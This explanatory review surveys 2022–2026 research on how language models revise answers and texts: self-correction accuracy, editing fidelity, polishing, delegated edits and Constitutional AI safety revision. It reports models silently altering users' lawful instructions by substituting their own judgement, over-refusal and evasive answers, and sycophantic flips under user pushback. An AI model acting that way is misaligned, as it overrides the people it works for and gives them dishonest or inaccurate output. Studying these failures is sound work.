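To correct an answer, a model has to notice the error and then find a better answer. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested these abilities separately on 709 four-option mathematics questions. The five main models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. The models could evidently detect some errors, but their accuracy hardly changed.

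Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then changes 5% of its right answers and 15% of its wrong ones. It turns four right answers wrong and corrects at most three, even though it is three times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one.

Next, Tao and colleagues told each model whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct option. All five did better than when they revised unaided, and GPT-4o gained the most, at 7.4 points. Ruling out a wrong answer leaves three options, so a random guess would be right 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its mistakes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, while GPT-4o was at chance. Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only about 17%, which suggests that they often repeated the answer just marked wrong. But every model kept at least 97% of its right answers. As with the answer key in 2023, much of the benefit came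 from preventing changes from right answers to wrong ones.

Crowdworkers did better at unaided revision, improving from 83% to 88% on average when they reviewed their own answers to the same questions. Two newer models did slightly worse on the second attempt, with GPT-5-mini falling from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%.

Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't reduce its uncertainty about the answer by rereading its own work, because this adds no outside information. The argument is too strong for problems like SAT, where the puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. A first attempt at such a problem fails because the model hasn't done enough work, and a second pass can do more. The argument is more convincing when the model is missing a fact and can't look it up.

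Stronger models may also make mistakes that are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 harder GSM8K problems and asked them to correct the answers they got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat, with 94% accuracy, corrected 16.7% of its mistakes. GPT-3.5, with 66.4%, corrected 26.8%, and Claude 3 Haiku, with 70.4%, corrected 29.1%. Li suggests that weaker models make more calculation errors, while stronger ones more often misread the problem or choose the wrong approach. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 mistakes, so its lower correction rate could be due to chance.

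Li tested correction only on wrong answers, so the harm rate, the share of correct answers that correction turns wrong, is unknown for each model. If the recovery rates are accurate, correction would lower DeepSeek-Chat's overall accuracy at a harm rate above about 1.1%, while the threshold for GPT-3.5 is almost 14%.

### Corrections and new errors in GPT-5.6 models

In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to choose the best of four designs for part of a system that runs language models. Each model could consult a simulator with a planted flaw. In half of the 58 problems, the flaw led the simulator to recommend the wrong design, and in the other half it distorted the predictions but the recommendation was still right. Each model attempted every problem three times, making 174 choices. After each choice, the researchers asked the model to review its decision and name any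 flaw that mattered.

| Model | Right before | New errors (harm rate) | Corrections (recovery rate) | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 15 (16.9%) | 17 (20.0%) | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 10 (11.2%) | 31 (36.5%) | 110 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 1 (0.7%) | 14 (66.7%) | 166 |

The two GPT-5.6 models started with the same score, so the difference in their gains comes entirely from how they revised. Terra had a net gain of only two, although 32 of its answers changed between right and wrong. GPT-6 Astra started much higher and still gained because it spoiled only one right answer. Across all 13 models, the review corrected 179 answers and introduced 50 new errors, and 12 models finished with more right answers than they started with.

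This is better evidence for revision than the 2023 results, but besides asking models to reconsider, the review directed their attention to flaws in the simulator and let them open files they had skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol read the altered code in 4% of its first attempts, but in 80% of conversations by the end of the review. Some of its corrections therefore probably came from reading code it had skipped at first.

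### False critiques and doubting users

The two GPT-5.6 models made all 25 of their new errors on problems where the simulator's recommendation was right. The flaw was real, but it didn't affect which design was best. A critique can therefore turn a correct answer into a wrong one even when the flaw it names is real, if the reviser draws the wrong conclusion from it.

Faulty reasoning from another model can also turn correct answers into wrong ones. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama had answered 83.8% correctly by itself, and Mistral 34.6%. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 answers, changed 10 from right to wrong, and reached 85.2%. Reitich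 didn't ask for a critique in either case, but the solutions gave the second model reasons to change its answers, as a critique would. Material from another model also led Llama to break more working computer programs.

A user who writes "You are wrong" pressures the model without giving it a reason. The resulting flip may look the same in the accuracy figures as one caused by a false critique, but the failure can be different. In the terms Ren and colleagues used for honesty, a false critique can change the model's belief, so that it sincerely gives a wrong answer. Under pressure to agree, the model may keep its belief and change only its statement, which makes the revision dishonest as well as inaccurate.

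CXM World's *Questioning AI Rarely Improves Its Answers, Study Finds* describes a test of how four models respond when their answers are questioned. Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often kept its answers when asked "Are you sure?" but tended to change them when told directly that it was wrong. *It agrees because you pushed back* cites SycEval, a 2025 study in which models changed right answers to wrong ones at a rate of 14.66%. Rebuttals containing citations were among the most damaging.

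An instruction can create similar pressure with no user present. Tao and colleagues asked five models to agree or disagree with an earlier rating of a film review, and the revised ratings were less accurate for all of them. When told to change a rating only if they could identify a specific error, the models revised far less often, and accuracy still fell, but by less.

A developer can separate the two causes by varying the objection. If the model changes a correct answer after a bare "You are wrong", no argument has misled it. If it changes the answer only when the message includes a faulty calculation, even one from an anonymous note, the likelier cause is a false critique. Checking the calculation would address the second failure but not the first, because a bare objection contains nothing to check.

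## Edits that change what a writer meant

When a model edits a person's essay, email or accounts, the standard is what that person wrote and wanted to say. A student's opinion of self-driving cars, for example, has no answer key to check it against. Fidelity is therefore the attribute most at risk.

### Student essays revised by people and by models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and model revisions of the same drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their work. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' second drafts show how they used the comments without a model's help.

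Each model worked under five separate instructions: improve the essay generally, make only necessary corrections, fix the grammar without changing the content, complete the essay, and expand it. Completing and expanding changed the essays most. But even when the models were asked to make only necessary corrections, their versions had 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns than the drafts, which made the essays less personal. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%.

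One grammar edit reversed a student's claim. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's version says "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It still concludes that America is not ready, but drops the "perhaps" and adds that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The student's reason now contradicts the conclusion, and the original sentence had no grammatical error.

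The prompts may have caused some of these changes. Every model received the expert's comments, which could cover claims, evidence and reasoning, even when the instruction allowed only grammar fixes. A model that acted on such comments broke that instruction while following another part of its prompt. But the comments can't explain everything, because the models' shift towards emotional vocabulary was even larger without them. Abdulhai and colleagues describe changed conclusions as frequent, but the examples they show don't establish how often this happened.

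They suspect that training on human approval is partly responsible. A model trained to please many raters may learn to write what most people find convincing, with no incentive to preserve an individual writer's meaning. They did not test this explanation.

### What embedding distance can show

Their main evidence for a change of meaning across all 86 essays comes from embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and its training places texts with similar content close together. Researchers often measure the similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

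$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

Abdulhai and colleagues embedded every draft and plotted the vectors in two dimensions, using the axes along which the essays varied most. The students' revisions moved their essays short distances in many directions. GPT-5-mini's revisions moved the essays further and mostly in the same direction, into an area of the plot with no human-written essays, even when it was instructed to make minimal edits. The researchers found similar patterns with other embedding models.

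The plots are good evidence that the models made a systematic change that the students did not. They are weaker evidence about meaning, because embeddings also reflect vocabulary and tone. A formal rewrite could shift an essay's embedding a long way without changing the argument, while swapping "perks" and "cons" in one sentence of a long essay might hardly shift it. The choice of axes can also exaggerate the effect, because a stylistic habit shared by every model revision is a large source of variation and can dominate the plot.

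A word count has the same limitation. The team measured how much each revision's word frequencies differed from the draft's, with 0 meaning identical. The students' revisions mostly scored 0.2 to 0.3, Claude Haiku's general revisions averaged 0.48, and many of GPT-5-mini's exceeded 0.7. Claude Haiku replaced the least vocabulary of the three models, yet it also produced the reversed claim.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) compares general similarity measures with checkers written for particular kinds of document. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g ruins a recipe but alters only one digit. The recipe checker catches this change because it compares quantities directly. The general measures, which included GPT-5.4 as an LLM judge, accounted for at most 25% of the variation in the specialised checkers' scores.

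### Essays written with a model's help

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 native English speakers in the United States wrote new essays on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without a language model and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 had the model generate less than 40% of their text, and the rest relied on it heavily.

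GPT-4o classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than among people who wrote unaided. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied as the unaided writers, so a developer who asked only about satisfaction would have missed both losses.

The trial's design can't establish the researchers' inference that the neutral essays failed to convey what their users really thought. The researchers assigned access to the model at random, but participants chose how much to use it, and people without a firm opinion may have been readier to let it write for them. There was also no earlier draft to compare with each essay. The trial shows that heavy use is correlated with neutral essays, but the 2021 essays are better evidence of what an edit does to an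 argument someone has already made.

### What polishing hides from the reader

A message can keep its literal content and still lose something the reader needs. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) examines how well a reader can judge a sender's hostility, rudeness or distress after a model has polished the message. Four small open models rewrote messages that people had already rated for these qualities. The main request was "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

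The reader was another model, trained to predict the human ratings from unpolished messages. Let $s$ be the human rating of message $m$, $\Pi(m)$ the polished version and $\rho$ the reader's estimate. The share of the signal that survives, called retention, is

$$\mathrm{Ret}(\Pi) = \frac{\mathrm{corr}\big(\rho(\Pi(m)),\, s\big)}{\mathrm{corr}\big(\rho(m),\, s\big)}$$

Retention of 100% means the reader ranks the polished messages as accurately as the originals. Chen and Chen used measures of classification accuracy instead of correlations for irony and topic, because these are categories. The table compares the mildest and most drastic polishers with back-translation, in which a program translated each message into German and back with no instruction to improve it.

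| Rewriting method | Tokens changed | Toxicity | Politeness | Irony | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 94% | 97% | 101% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 42% | 67% | 101% | 98% |
| Back-translation | 21% | 92% | 89% | 97% | 98% |

Back-translation changed twice as many tokens as Qwen3-14B but kept most of the signal, so rewording alone doesn't explain Llama's losses. Llama removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it and repeated punctuation from 84%. In one comment, it changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which keeps the prediction but removes the contempt. Across all conditions tested, retention of toxicity fell by 9.7 percentage points for each additional 10% of tokens changed, while retention of irony or topic fell by less than one point.

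The losses were greatest at the extremes. After Llama's polishing, the reader rated the most toxic fifth of messages 1.88 standard deviations less toxic, compared with 0.16 for the least toxic fifth. Distress ratings rose instead, by 0.61 standard deviations for calm messages but only 0.27 for the most distressed ones, which narrowed the gap between them.

To test whether readers could learn to allow for polishing, Chen and Chen retrained their reader model on polished messages. Its correlation with the human toxicity ratings rose from 0.345 to 0.533, still far below the 0.830 it had reached on the originals. Telling a general-purpose language model that an AI had polished the message closed only 6% of the gap between its results on polished and original messages. A reader can't distinguish an irritated message from a furious one if polishing makes them nearly identical.

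In a simulation where half the senders polished their messages with Llama, ranking by toxicity identified 73% of the most hostile senders who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who polished. This would matter to a moderator looking for abuse, but the sender may not mind, since people who ask for polish often want to sound less angry. A tenant writing a fourth complaint about a broken boiler, however, probably wants it to sound more urgent than the first, so deleting the anger can misrepresent what the tenant means.

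Asking a model to preserve the writer's exact tone didn't reliably fix the problem. One model followed the instruction but changed almost nothing, and another didn't follow it. All four polishers had between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and no people read the polished messages, so the experiment can't show how much human readers lose or how strongly the models in current email programs smooth a message. But the difference between Qwen3-14B and Llama shows that polishing doesn't have to cause this much loss.

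### Corrections nobody asked for

Some edits lower fidelity by making the text more accurate. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses its title term for cases where a model corrects a source it was supposed to reproduce faithfully. Suppose a student writes that Confucius was a US philosopher of the Civil War period, and a teacher asks a model to summarise the essay. If the summary correctly calls Confucius a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, it misreports what the student wrote and hides the mistake from the teacher.

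To measure this, Li and colleagues planted errors in 1,000 Wikipedia texts. In one method, GPT-4o replaced a name, place or other entity with a plausible alternative of the same type. The other method added random noise $\delta$ to the entity's embedding $v$ and chose the vocabulary word $w$ whose embedding $v_w$ was closest to the result:

$$\hat v = v + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \hat e = \arg\max_{w}\, \cos(\hat v,\, v_w)$$

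A small $\alpha$ might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr", while a larger one gives a less similar name. Eight models, including GPT-4o and three small Llama models, were then asked to summarise the altered texts, rephrase them while preserving their meaning, or answer questions about them.

Each output fell into one of four categories. An output with only the planted error was faithful to the source, and one with only the original fact counted as harmful factuality. The other two categories were outputs with both and outputs with neither. Outputs with neither are hard to interpret because a summary can leave out a name just to save space. A restored fact isn't always a correction from memory, since the rest of a Wikipedia text may reveal the right answer.

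Harmful factuality was more common in larger models, perhaps because a model can only restore facts it has learned. A simple instruction roughly halved the rate. The rates were low in some settings, and the models are now old, but the trend with size means that greater knowledge alone won't solve the problem.

Whether the correction does harm depends on the job. An editor of a company newsletter would welcome a corrected date, while a lawyer summarising a witness statement needs the wrong date to stay. A model can serve both by leaving the text alone and pointing out the error separately. The newsletter editor then has to make the correction, but the lawyer's summary doesn't misreport what the witness said.

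Recent models also make silent changes when they draft from instructions. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%. The combined rate for the other 13 models was 5.8%, and the highest individual rate among them was 13.8%, for Gemini 4 Neon. AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude changes and in about three-quarters of cases received an admission that the model had substituted its own judgement.

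These requests gave the models instructions rather than a finished text, so the rates don't apply directly to edits. Still, softening a negotiated term distorts the writer's meaning in much the same way as the change to the student's claim about self-driving cars. The gap between models of the same generation also suggests that developers can avoid most of these changes without making models less capable.

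### Twenty edits that should cancel out

People often ask for many edits to one file, and checking each result would normally require a correct version to compare it with. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using edits that a model can undo. Their test, DELEGATE-52, contains 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. In one task, a model splits an organisation's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then, in a fresh session, merges them back into one file in date order. If it does both steps correctly, the merged file matches the original ledger.

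For an original document $s$ and a reconstruction $\hat s_k$ after $k$ edits, the score is

$$RS@k = \mathrm{sim}(s,\, \hat s_{k})$$

Each field has its own similarity function, $\mathrm{sim}$, which runs from 0 to 1. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Listing the same ingredients in a different order does not lower the score. The researchers put 19 models through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The table gives four of the results as percentages.

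| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

The first three were frontier models in early 2026 and lost about 25% on average, compared with 50% across all 19 models. These percentages are drops in weighted similarity, so a 25% loss doesn't mean that one word in four was wrong.

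Most of the damage came in sudden drops. Round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs included at least one. A user who finds the first few edits perfect therefore has little assurance that the next one will be. Weaker models mainly deleted content, while the frontier models' files had more content that was present but wrong, which is probably harder to spot.

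Longer documents scored much lower. After 20 edits by GPT-5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 and those of about 10,000 scored 59.9. Removing irrelevant files from the prompt raised GPT-5.4's final score in the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it tools to read and write files and run code lowered the score to 68.3, although the tool set-up was basic. In a longer run of 100 edits, its score kept falling, though more slowly, and ended at 58.7.

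Translation chains show a similar drift. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, found that distortions build up as models repeatedly process their own output, and that careful prompting reduces them. Their claim that the degradation is inevitable looks too strong as a general rule, because 17 of the 19 models in DELEGATE-52 completed the Python tasks with essentially no loss.

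After the paper prompted discussion about how reliable AI systems are for delegated work, the researchers explained its limits in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of whether content survives a long series of edits with little human checking. It doesn't measure whether a model completed a user's task or satisfied the user. They put the loss at roughly 19–34% for strong models, which matches the range for the paper's five best models, and at under 1% for Python.

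Microsoft adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage through repeated checks and specialised tools, which is plausible, but it gives no figures for how much these help. The clarification also limits the test's use as evidence about mixed edits. Without a score for how good the edited files seemed, the test can show that damage occurred, but not that a rising total concealed it.

There appear to be no published DELEGATE-52 scores for later models. They probably do better, since scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4 in 16 months. *WordEval* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It tests edits to Word documents and checks both the requested change and the content that should stay the same. Of the 59 valid but incorrect documents that Claude Opus 5 produced, four had changes in the wrong place, one had an unrequested change, and most of the others had the wrong settings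 or structure. Unwanted changes were therefore a small part of that model's errors, but the breakdown does not show how errors build up when one file goes through twenty edits.

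## Edits that make a text safer or more civil

An edit for safety has to change the meaning of the text. If a draft explains how to shoplift, the revision should leave out the instructions. But a safety edit can make an answer less helpful by also cutting harmless advice, and an edit for civility can remove the writer's point along with the insults.

### How Constitutional AI revises an answer

The best-known method for safety revision comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*. They started with a model of 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it often complied with harmful requests. They also wrote 16 short principles about harmlessness, which served as the "constitution". Each harmful request then went through the same steps:

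1. The model writes a draft. When a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an invented app called VeryEasyHack.
2. A program draws one of the principles at random. Each principle has an instruction for criticising the draft and another for revising it.
3. The model criticises the draft. In the wifi example, it wrote that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
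4. The model rewrites the draft. The new answer advised against the hack and warned of legal trouble.
5. The program draws again, and the model criticises and rewrites its latest version, until there are four revisions.

Bai and colleagues did this for 182,831 harmful requests, about three-quarters of them written by a model. They fine-tuned a new model on the requests paired with the revisions from all four rounds. They left the drafts and critiques out of the training data, so the new model learned to give the safer answer straight away.

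The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content, and later ones made only small changes. A published example about shoplifting shows that these later changes can make an answer worse. The first revision said that theft is unethical and illegal, and suggested food banks and assistance programmes. The second critique described this answer as perfect, but the model reworded it anyway. The fourth critique said that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, although nothing in the request suggested that a child was involved. The fourth revision still said that stealing is wrong but left out that it is illegal.

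Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. For their larger models, revising without a critique gave almost the same harmlessness scores. They kept the critiques mainly because they make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

### Harmlessness rose and helpfulness fell

The team scored the drafts and revisions with three preference models (also called reward models). One was trained on people's comparisons of harmlessness, one on comparisons of helpfulness, and one on both. With each revision, the harmlessness and combined scores rose while the helpfulness score fell. The average revision was therefore a mixed edit.

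It is hard to tell how much of the fall in the helpfulness score was a real loss. All the test requests were designed to draw out harmful answers, and a model that scores only helpfulness may well rate a clear guide to shoplifting highly. The edit is meant to remove that guide, which would lower the score. But the score would also fall if a revision dropped useful advice, such as a suggestion to try food banks, and the published averages don't separate the two. Bai and colleagues add that preference models become less well calibrated at high scores, so the size of the later gains is also uncertain.

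### What Anthropic did to keep answers helpful

An earlier Anthropic model, trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness, often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable message, it could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers for being harmless.

Bai and colleagues took several steps to avoid a repeat. They mixed ordinary helpful answers into the fine-tuning data, two for each of 135,296 harmless prompts. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model judged which of two answers was less harmful, but people still judged helpfulness. They also reworded some principles to discourage accusatory or overreacting answers. When the judging model reasoned step by step, it always put almost all the probability on one answer, so they capped that probability at 60%. Without the cap, the trained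 model gave more extreme responses.

After the first stage, the model was less helpful than either of the models trained on human feedback. After the second stage, crowdworkers found it less harmful than those models at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. With too much training, however, it began to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests, much like the repeated openings that Baldo and colleagues found in counselling replies.

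These harmlessness ratings also partly measure helpfulness. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. That rule is sensible for choosing an assistant, but it means a model could raise its "harmlessness" score just by explaining its refusals better.

### Which later tests measured helpfulness

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tried one round of critique and revision on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed each model's tendency to refuse, so that any improvement would come from the revision. On 90 harmful requests, the two models based on Llama became much safer. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved less, often because their critiques did not identify the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

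The study did not measure how helpful the revisions were. It includes benchmark scores for general knowledge and reasoning, but these compare the models before and after the researchers suppressed refusals. While writing their prompts, the researchers noticed that early versions led models to flag and change harmless answers, so they added the words "if necessary" to the instruction about refusing. They don't report how often this happened before or after the change.

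Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, measured helpfulness in the trained model, not in individual revisions. Zhang repeated both stages of Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, using about 10,000 revised answers and then 5,000 pairs of answers ranked by GPT-4o. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The score on MT-Bench, a general test of two-turn conversations, fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10.

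Zhang treats this loss of helpfulness as a trade-off for harmlessness and suggests that the model may refuse some toxic questions. But the trained model also sometimes ended an answer by repeating the same polite sign-off, which points to a different cause. Zhang traced the repetition to the revised answers, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The score fell by only 0.22 points on the first turn but by 1.00 on the second. The fine-tuning data also appear to have lacked the ordinary helpful answers that Anthropic mixed in. The replication is therefore good evidence that careless training on safety revisions can reduce helpfulness, but weak evidence that safer answers have to be less helpful.

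*Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the constitution used in Constitutional AI with articles of the French Penal Code. A model sorts each request into one of five themes, such as fraud or discrimination. A model then criticises its own answer against the relevant articles and revises it once. The researchers compared this method with four rounds of Constitutional AI revision, without the training stages, on 1,000 adversarial requests. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5, the main judge, rated harmful.

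| Model | Draft | After Constitutional AI | After Statutory AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 57.3% | 14.9% | 5.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 29.5% | 21.8% |

The evaluation considered helpfulness only as part of a second score. The judge gave each revision 1 or 0, mainly for reducing harm, but was supposed to consider usefulness if an answer became evasive or offered no meaningful guidance. In every published result, this score equals 100% minus the share of harmful answers. For example, after Statutory AI, 3.6% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were harmful and its score was 96.4%. Either hardly any safe answer was useless or the judge ignored usefulness, and the score doesn't show which.

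Delage and colleagues read the answers and found that some revisions were too strict, "almost rude" and emotionally detached, so they added an instruction to be kind and empathetic. They did not measure whether it worked. The same prompt bans anything that could encourage harm, even in a fictional or creative context. This might spoil a crime novelist's scene, but the test included no harmless requests that would reveal the problem.

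In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), researchers rewrote selected training answers to unsafe requests as refusals. The model trained on these answers, OLMo2-7B, scored higher on several safety benchmarks but noticeably lower on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that a cautious model may refuse. A developer who tested only on harmful requests would have seen a clear improvement and missed this loss.

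### Revising only when something is wrong

The shoplifting answer lost a fact because the loop kept revising it after it was already good. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *Reflect* by having the model score its draft from 1 to 5 on every principle and revise only if at least one score is below 3.

On a constitution that GPT-4.1-mini already followed closely, violations made up 0.27% of the principle-by-principle judgments before revision, 0.20% after Reflect and 0.60% after one cycle of a version of Self-Refine. These rates are too low to support a firm conclusion, but they fit the idea that unnecessary revision introduces faults. On a harder constitution, Self-Refine reduced violations to 1.8% and Reflect to 3.5%, but Self-Refine used about twice as many tokens.

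Bell and colleagues also checked for side effects. Accuracy on school mathematics did not change, and accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by less than two points. In a separate test, revised answers scored 4.80 out of 5 for helpfulness, but the drafts have no matching score, so how revision changed helpfulness is unknown.

A follow-up by the same group, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trains models to make the decision themselves. A third of the examples in its first training stage end with the model keeping its draft, a case missing from the training data for HelpSteer3 and ReFeed. In the second stage, the reward compares each revision with its draft. It also compares the draft with the original model's answer, because a model could otherwise earn rewards by writing bad drafts and then fixing them. The judge in the main evaluation picks the answer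 that better follows the given principles as a whole, so it may miss a loss that no principle covers.

### Safety edits that make answers more helpful

An edit can make an answer safer without making it less helpful. In *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a model first rewrites a sensitive request to bring out a legitimate need behind it, then revises its own answer to meet that need safely. An LLM judge compared each revision with its draft twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The next table gives results for four of the seven models on DoNotAnswer, a set of 939 risky prompts.

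| Model | Revision more helpful | Revision less helpful | Equally harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.1% | 3.7% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.7% | 18.2% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.0% | 37.2% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 55.2% | 96.9% |

Qwen's revisions brought gains with almost no losses, probably because many of the drafts were refusals or stock warnings, which left a lot of room to add safe help. Training that rewards safe completions, meaning answers that help as far as safety allows, has the same aim. But the method didn't work for every model. Mistral 7B mostly repeated the pattern of its first answer, and more than half of its revisions were less helpful than the drafts. Llama-3.1-8B gained on average, but over a third of its revisions were less helpful.

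The judge agreed with the majority of human raters on 75.5% of helpfulness comparisons in a sample of 50, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but Manoranjan and colleagues found the same overall pattern with two other judges.

### Three checks for a civil edit

Making an uncivil argument more civil can change the point its writer wanted to make, so fidelity is again the attribute most at risk. *Text Detoxification* (2025) finds that earlier methods for rewriting toxic posts struggled to remove toxicity while preserving meaning. One of them, YOPO, largely kept the meaning but left much of the toxicity.

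*Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) addresses the problem by checking each edit separately. It counts an argument as inappropriate if it uses toxic emotions, is hard to understand, or shows no seriousness or openness to other views. The last criterion makes some change of meaning part of the goal, because an argument that rejects every other view can't be made to seem open to them without changing what its writer appears to believe.

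Their system suggests edits to single sentences. An edit must pass three checks:

- *Similarity*: an embedding model compares the sentence before and after the edit. The similarity must be above 0.676, a threshold that the researchers set using a large collection of human edits, so that nearly all of those would pass.
- *Fluency*: a classifier judges whether the edit leaves the sentence at least as fluent as before.
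- *Edit pattern*: a small model trained on human edits looks at the sequence of words kept, deleted, added and replaced. The sequence must not be more unusual than nearly all human ones. An edit that changes scattered words across a long sentence tends to fail.

An edit that fails any check counts as a failure, so smoother grammar can't make up for a lost meaning. The reward for a set of edits $E$ to an argument $a$ is

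$$R(a,E) = 0.5\,r_{\text{arg}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{edit}}$$

Here $r_{\text{edit}}$ is the share of edits that pass all three checks, and $r_{\text{arg}}$ is a classifier's appropriateness score for the whole argument after the program applies only the passing edits. If three of four edits pass and the resulting argument scores 0.6, the reward is 0.675. The reward is still a weighted sum, so a more appropriate argument can make up for some failed edits.

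### Appropriateness against similarity

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with this reward and tested it on 225 inappropriate arguments. They also trained a version for appropriateness alone. The table's first column shows the share of arguments that the classifier labeled appropriate after editing. The similarity score compares the whole edited argument with the original.

| System | Judged appropriate | Similarity | Edits passing all checks | Overall score |
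|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 0.404 | 0.707 | 54% | 0.18 |
| Trained for appropriateness alone | 0.898 | 0.326 | 32% | 0.24 |
| Full reward, 1 round | 0.422 | 0.742 | 67% | 0.20 |
| Full reward, 11 rounds | 0.662 | 0.499 | 38% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, not trained for the task | 0.618 | 0.630 | 62% | 0.21 |

Training for appropriateness alone more than doubled the share of arguments judged appropriate, but cut their similarity to the originals by more than half. Training with the full reward preserved similarity, but made only about four more of the 225 arguments appropriate than the untrained model did. Its main benefit was a larger share of edits that a writer could accept one by one.

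The overall score is the cube root of similarity × appropriateness ÷ perplexity. Perplexity is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily, so predictable wording raises the score. No system in the table scored higher overall than the version trained for appropriateness alone, even though that version had the lowest similarity. Its appropriateness score of 0.898 may also be too high, because the training reward and the test used the same classifier.

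Checking that each edit was similar to the sentence it replaced was not enough to protect the whole argument. When the researchers used this check without the other two, about 95% of the edits passed, yet the similarity of the whole argument fell to 0.376, almost as low as with no checks. Many small changes can evidently add up to a different argument.

Repeated editing had a similar effect. When the fully trained system edited its own output for 11 rounds, appropriateness rose by 0.240 and similarity fell by 0.243. Even in the last round, 85% of the edits passed the similarity check. But the check compares each sentence with its version from the previous round, so it doesn't measure how far the argument has moved from the original.

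The effect on fluency is less clear. The share of edits passing the fluency check fell from 76% to 45%, and the paper describes the arguments as less fluent by the end. Yet their perplexity improved from 38.5 to 26.6. The text may have become more generic, and so easier for a language model to predict but not necessarily better written.

The size of the trade-off depends on the editor. GPT-5 made about as many arguments appropriate as the trained system did in its sixth round, but its edits had a higher similarity to the original arguments (0.630, compared with 0.568 for the trained system).

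### Why the raters preferred the last round

Three native English speakers then ranked four versions of each of 100 arguments by overall quality. They put the round 11 version first in 82% of cases and the round 1 version first in 9%.

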